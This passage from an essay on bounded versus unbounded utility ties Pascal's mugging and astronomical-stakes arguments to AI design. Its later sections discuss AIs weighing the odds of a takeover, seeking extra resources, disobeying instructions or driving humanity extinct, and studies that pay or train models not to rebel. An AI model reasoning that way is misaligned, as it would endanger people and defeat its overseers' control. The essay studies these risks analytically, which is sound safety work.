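where the fractions are probabilities. Replace each outcome in L with the coin flip that beats it. If improving every part of a gamble improves the whole, the result must be better than L. But when you collect the terms, you get

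½X₀ + ¼X₂ + ⅛X₃ + …

This is L with X₁ replaced by the worse X₀, so it must also be worse than L. To keep unbounded utility, you have to deny either that improving every part of a gamble improves the whole or that preferences cover all such gambles.

### Can you ever face such a gamble?

Mennen had already heard the usual reply, that you don't need preferences about gambles you could never face. A casino, for example, would need unlimited funds to offer the St. Petersburg game. A more mathematical version of the reply supposes that the nth outcome is worth 2^n and has a prior probability proportional to 1/3^n. The expected utility is then finite, because its terms are proportional to (2/3)^n and have a finite sum. Evidence that had a probability of e can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/e, so your expected utility stays finite whatever you see. No evidence could convince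 you that the probabilities were 1/2^n, as the St. Petersburg game requires.

Several revisions of Savage's theory use related ideas. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's “Foundations of Statistics,” and Other Models* adds a condition called truncation-continuity and drops the bound on utility, so the theory can handle any distribution with a finite average. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* drops the requirement that you can compare every pair of options. *Utility need not be bounded*, a forum post, proposes axioms that allow the St. Petersburg game but exclude a version in which every other prize is a loss. When a commenter objected that some people give such games a nonzero probability and have preferences about them, the author answered that the games lie outside the scope of utility theory. These alternatives show that Savage's theorem doesn't by itself settle whether utility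 is bounded, but your expected utility still has to converge under your prior.

With linear utility and an ordinary complexity prior, expected utility does not converge. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, a draft proof, considers universes that match everything you have seen so far and then run a happy life m↑↑↑m times. Specifying m takes about log m bits, so the prior probability of such a universe is some constant divided by m. Its contribution to expected utility is then proportional to (m↑↑↑m)/m, which grows without limit as m increases.

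De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a more general result. He assumed that the agent gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations, and that a program can calculate a positive lower bound for each of these probabilities. If the utility function is also computable, expected utilities converge only if utility is bounded. To prove this, he turned each program that outputs a number into a hypothesis whose utility is at least that number. The largest output of the first j programs grows faster than any computable function of j, so it is large enough to offset the falling probabilities infinitely often. Infinitely many terms of the sum are therefore at least 1 in size, so the sum can't converge.

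De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended this to an agent that acts repeatedly and whose utility depends only on what it perceives. He listed several ways to avoid the problem, such as considering fewer hypotheses, caring about things other than perceptions, or using a utility function that no program can calculate. He suggested that the simplest was to bound utility.

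De Blanc's theorem also doesn't apply to a leverage prior. The leverage penalty grows with the number of lives at stake, so the prior's probabilities can fall below any lower limit that a program could calculate. The theorem therefore doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim that complexity and leverage penalties together would make the sums converge. But Mennen's objection still applies, because the expected population could still be infinite even though the penalty makes it unlikely that you control a huge one.

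The draft proof raises another problem, which is that the penalty assumes you could have been any of the people at stake. This doesn't hold if those at stake are beings that can suffer but can't make decisions. Yudkowsky had suggested applying the penalty to the points in a network of causes instead of to people. This would cover such beings, but he applied it only to finite networks.

In a later discussion of Christiano's result, one commenter argued that we face such gambles as soon as we think about cosmology. The commenter saw at least a 5% chance that civilisations could last extraordinarily long by using almost no energy, and perhaps a 20% chance that the universe is far larger than the part we can reach. Either could multiply the number of happy lives by more than 10^100, and further assumptions could multiply it again. Another participant thought that unreachable regions shouldn't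 affect our choices, and that computing errors would eventually limit even the most efficient civilisation. The dispute depends partly on physics and partly on whether you can give still larger worlds a low enough probability.

### A finite amount of reality

Mennen granted one exception. Suppose there is only a finite amount of reality to go round, and each experience has a share of it, called its measure. Linear utility could then mean weighting the value of each experience by its measure and adding up the results:

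U = ∫ u dμ

Here u is the value of an experience, μ is its measure, and all the measures add up to 1. If no experience has a value above M, U can't exceed M either. If there is also a limit to how bad an experience can be, expected utilities always converge.

Yudkowsky had suggested something similar in *Pascal's Muggle* when he asked what kind of reality would justify both penalties. In his picture, every mathematically possible universe exists and has an amount of "magical reality fluid" that halves with each extra bit in its shortest program. The parts of a universe share its fluid equally, so each of N parts gets 1/N of the total. He chose the silly name to show how confused he was about the idea. But the idea would explain the leverage penalty, because each life in a huge universe would get very little of the fluid.

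A mugger has little to offer an agent that values measure. Suppose the agent thinks its own measure is 10^−100, and the mugger claims to control 3↑↑↑3 times as much. The total measure is only 1, so he can be right only if the agent's measure is really less than 1/3↑↑↑3. If the agent gives this a probability of 10^−110, paying him gains at most 10^−110 in expectation, however large a number he names. That is a ten-billionth of what the agent thought its own life was worth.

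Mennen still rejected linear utility, partly because there may be no such measure. Unless you are certain that one exists, you still need to decide what you would value without it. You could choose a measure to care about, but he saw no reason to value an experience in one place more than the same experience elsewhere if neither is more real. A commenter answered that we already care whether a simple program can find a mind in a physical process, or whether this takes a program so absurdly complicated that it could also find minds in traffic lights. Measures might be natural in the same way without being physically real. Mennen accepted this, but replied that an infinite universe might look the same everywhere. No place would then be easier to specify than any other, so there would be no natural way to divide a finite total among them. Even with a suitable measure, he thought some of his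 other objections to linear utility would still apply.

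## What follows for AI goals and for arguments from astronomical stakes?

Mennen doesn't discuss AI design in either post. It came up in the comments on Mowshowitz's reply, where he gave AI as one of his reasons for exploring unbounded utility. A commenter asked why, since people with bounded utility presumably wouldn't want to build an AI with unbounded utility. Mowshowitz answered that an AI should serve more people than just its builder. He preferred a goal such as coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. He argued that the combined values of a practically unlimited group are practically unlimited too, even if each member's utility has a low bound.

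Whether that is right depends on who is in the group. If 8 billion people each have a utility of at most 1, their total can't exceed 8 billion. The total is unbounded only if the group can grow without limit, which means including people who don't exist yet and whose number depends on what the AI does. Each new person with a good life then adds about the same amount however many others there are, which is very close to the linear utility hypothesis. The commenter saw no need to make concessions to people who won't exist until after the AI does, because our own utility functions already reflect how much we care about them. Someone who thinks future people have an equal claim would side with Mowshowitz.

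### What a ceiling prevents

Suppose an AI maximises expected utility, and its utility runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. If 10^100 good lives already score close to 1, the AI won't risk them for a 10% chance of 10^102. These bounds also limit what a mugger can extort. If the AI assigns probability p to his promise or threat being genuine, it will give up at most p units of utility to satisfy him, however large a number he names.

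An AI with bounded utility may still want more resources. For example, an AI's only goal might be to make a million paperclips, with a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If it estimates its chance of success at 0.999, and extra factories, backup computers and guards would raise this to 0.9999, acquiring them would add 0.0009 to its expected utility, and its goal gives it no reason not to. The bound does affect how much risk it will take. If a failed attempt to seize the extra resources would get it shut down, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 0.09%. An AI that valued paperclips linearly would accept a far higher chance of failure if the possible gain in paperclips were large enough.

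### Paying an AI to cooperate

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes using this caution as a safety measure. The concern is an AI with goals its developers didn't intend and some chance of taking over the world. The developers would promise to pay it for cooperating and let it spend the money more or less as it likes. If the AI values resources linearly and thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of succeeding, the developers would have to offer it more than half the universe. If it also thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay, they would have to offer more than 98%.

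Forethought's example of a better utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments. This can never exceed 1, and it already reaches 0.993 at $500. A 50% chance of the whole universe is therefore worth about 0.5. For a 51% chance of receiving x dollars to be worth more, the developers need

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

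which requires about $394. If the AI were 90% sure of being paid, about $81 would be enough. Spread out as a wage, with the AI discounting the future at 10% a year, $394 comes to about 10 cents a day.

No payment works if the AI is at least as confident of taking over as it is of being paid. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs might be that confident. It hopes to make deals with less powerful ones first, paying them to reveal their real goals or to do safety research.

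Someone also has to choose where the curve flattens. Lowering the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.000001, so that it flattens later, raises the price of cooperation to $3.94 million, which Forethought thinks could still be worth paying for a very capable AI. If the curve flattens too early, as it does with a coefficient of 1, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of any payment, however large.

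Forethought concedes that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe seems unwise. Mennen inferred a ceiling on utility from what people would choose, whereas Forethought picks a much lower one because it would make AIs easier to bargain with, so its proposal is not evidence about human values. It does give a reason to think such an AI wouldn't argue itself out of its caution, because the AI's choices satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and nobody could exploit it through a series of losing trades.

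But the function has no lower bound. If w could become very negative, utility would fall exponentially, and threats would be even more effective than under linear utility. Forethought discusses a related danger, that an AI that cared only about human welfare, and valued it along this curve, might disobey a useful instruction because it slightly raised the risk of a hellish future. The AI might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this curve with the goal of maximising welfare. Mennen's bounded utility, which has a lower bound as well as an upper one, would reduce this danger.

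A commenter on the forum version of *Risk-Averse AIs* objected that nobody yet knows how to give a superintelligent AI any chosen preferences. If we learned how, the commenter added, it would be odd if we could make an AI cautious in pursuing paperclips but couldn't stop it from wanting to cover the universe with them. Forethought replies that caution is an easier target for training. A trainer can calculate which of two gambles a risk-averse agent should choose, but may not be able to tell whether an AI has followed instructions across millions of lines of code. Many different degrees of caution would also be enough.

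The harder problem is that trainers can offer only small gambles, while the choice that matters is enormous. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model was trained on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then asked about prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, it chose a safe "Cooperate" option about 2% of the time. Training on examples of cautious answers raised this to about 70%, and training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%. These are large effects from inexpensive training, but the best versions still chose to rebel about a third of the time, and the questions were only hypothetical.

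In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead wrote a constitution describing an agent with Forethought's kind of caution and trained models to take on that character. These models never saw the test's format during training, but they did about as well as models trained directly on it. On two of the four models tested, the caution also carried over better to unfamiliar situations.

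### How current models gamble

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that ordinary training to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. But the newest models are often close to risk-neutral. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models a coin flip for 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued it at about 7.6 guaranteed tokens and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral on the paper's scale. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models simply calculate the average. If so, these models treat the number of tokens as utility, which makes their utility linear by default.

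The same models become more cautious as dollar stakes grow. Mikaelson and colleagues offered them coin flips that paid either 0.5 or 1.5 times an average prize, and raised that average from $10 to $10 million. To avoid the gamble, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of the average at $10 and 15% at $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol would give up nothing at $10 and about 8% at $10 million. This doesn't show that any of them has bounded utility. Someone with logarithmic utility, which is unbounded, and no other money would give up 13% at every size. All the bets were at even odds, so they are little evidence of how the models would treat a Pascal's mugger.

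*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer by asking 28 models what they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game, with prizes in dollars. The expected prize is infinite, but 26 of the models named a finite amount at the more random of two settings, and the median was $10. When the game stopped after 20 tosses, which makes its expected prize $21, 26 of the 28 bid in line with that figure. Many models would therefore pay more for the game with its biggest prizes removed. So although their low bids on the full game look like a human reaction, they are poor evidence that the models value large sums less, and may only reflect what people usually say about a famous puzzle.

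### Astronomical waste

People also use expected value to argue about the future of humanity. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom argued that the energy stars are already giving off could support an enormous number of happy lives, and that every year's delay in settling space wastes some of it. But the settled period could last for billions of years, so a delay would prevent only a small share of those lives, while extinction would prevent all of them. Bostrom concluded that anyone who adds up the value of lives should put safety far ahead of speed. If the period would last a billion years, for example, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 10 million years.

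A ceiling on utility weakens the complaint about waste and strengthens the case for safety. Suppose utility again follows the curve n/(n + K), with K at 10^15, and that 10^50 people will live if humanity survives. Losing 1% of them to delay lowers utility by about 10^−37, while extinction lowers it by almost 1.

Under the ceiling, it also makes almost no difference whether survival would lead to 10^50 lives or 10^100:

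| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Lives if humanity survives | Expected lives gained | Bounded utility gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10^50 | 10^48 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 10^100 | 10^98 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10^30 | 10^50 | 10^20 | 10^−30 |
| 1 in 10^30 | 10^100 | 10^70 | 10^−30 |

If utility is linear, a nearly hopeless plan to protect the larger future is far better than a good plan to protect the smaller one, because 10^70 is 10^22 times as large as 10^48. The ceiling on utility reverses this ranking and makes the good plan much better.

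The same is true when the alternative is helping people now. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity will soon die out whatever else you do, and that you could instead save a billion people from an unrelated disease. On this curve, those lives add about 10^−6 if humanity dies out and practically nothing if 10^50 people follow, so saving them is worth about 10^−7. Reducing the chance of extinction is better only if the reduction is more than about 1 in 10 million. A linear agent would prefer even a reduction of 1 in 10^30, which gains 10^20 expected lives. But the ceiling also has the unattractive consequence that curing the disease hardly matters unless humanity is about to end.

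Yudkowsky didn't think the case for preventing extinction depended on tiny probabilities. In *Pascal's Muggle*, he called figures like 10^80, the number of atoms within range of our telescopes, "small large numbers". He argued that people alive before very powerful AI is created should expect plenty of reasonable chances to affect that many lives, so they have no reason to pursue remote ones. He later said that people working on extinction risks shouldn't argue from low probabilities of large impacts. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, agreed that high stakes neither rule out a project nor establish that it is good. He also thought that people who compare a tiny chance of saving 10^30 lives with a good chance of saving one often forget that helping one person can have large effects later.

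For an agent with linear utility, though, Yudkowsky's distinction requires a reason to ignore possibilities larger than the known universe. If such an agent gives a future of 10^100 lives even a 1 in 10^10 chance, that future contributes 10^90 expected lives and outweighs a guaranteed future of 10^80 lives. Yudkowsky relied on the leverage penalty to prevent this. A ceiling on utility also prevents it, without assuming anything about the size of the universe.

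### A small part of a vast universe

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has argued that people should value happy lives linearly even if their utility really does level off. His argument begins with a smooth curve that always rises as the number of happy people increases, such as a logarithm. He then assumes that reality is vast. He relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, but any sufficiently large universe would do. The total number of happy people is then enormous, and nothing we do changes it by more than a tiny fraction. A small enough piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight. If B people exist elsewhere and we add x, then

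U(B + x) ≈ U(B) + U′(B) × x

where U′(B) is the slope of the curve at B. Only x depends on us, so we should maximise its expected value.

This could undo much of what a ceiling achieves. If 10^110 happy people exist elsewhere and the curve is the same, with K still at 10^15, the extinction gamble is about ten times as good as the sure civilisation, as it is under linear utility. A future of 10^100 lives is again worth about 10^50 times as much as one of 10^50. The mugger also gains, because $5 buys much less utility when so many people already exist. The probability below which this agent is sure to refuse him falls from 10^−18 to about 10^−113.

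Mennen answers this kind of argument by saying that utility can be linear over a limited range without being linear everywhere. In the comments on *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, he said that someone who accepts linear utility if the moral universe is bounded needn't accept it if the moral universe is unbounded. This protects his argument about convergence, because a mugger can always name a number far larger than the number of people who exist elsewhere, and utility levels off before reaching it. But his reply leaves open how an agent should choose among the much smaller outcomes it might affect.

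Hubinger's conclusion also depends on the shape of the curve. The approximation works only if x is small compared with the distance over which the slope changes, and on some curves that distance doesn't grow with B. With Forethought's type of curve, adding B to every option multiplies every shortfall from the ceiling by the same factor:

1 − U(B + x) = e^(−αB) × e^(−αx)

The ranking of the options therefore stays the same. An agent that valued lives this way, with α at 10^−15, would refuse the extinction gamble however many people lived elsewhere. It also wouldn't need to research the welfare of ancient Egyptians. Forethought recommends the curve for AIs partly because trainers wouldn't need to know what other resources an AI counts as its own. But only linear and exponential curves have this property over all possible amounts, good and bad, and none of them is bounded in both directions.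 An agent with Mennen's two-sided limit therefore can't make choices completely independently of what exists elsewhere.

Hubinger thought that if the argument failed, it would most likely be because similar people across the multiverse may make the same choices for the same reasons, so each of us in effect decides for many. He doubted the correlation was strong enough to matter. A commenter added that the argument covers only gambles that turn out differently in different branches, such as a bet on a quantum coin. A mathematical conjecture is either true in every branch or false in every branch, so if everyone similar to you stakes their civilisation on the same false one, they all lose together, and the total may change by far more than a tiny fraction.

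You could also reject the assumption that value is one total for the whole of reality. Hubinger considered this but thought that caring about happy people per universe was as strange as caring about happy people per acre. Christiano, whose view is close to the one Hubinger found strange, tentatively thinks that twice as much flourishing within a given universe is nearly twice as good, but that a universe ten billion times larger might be only slightly more important, or no more important. On that view, the case for preventing extinction depends on how much we can change its probability and how much of our universe's flourishing is at stake.
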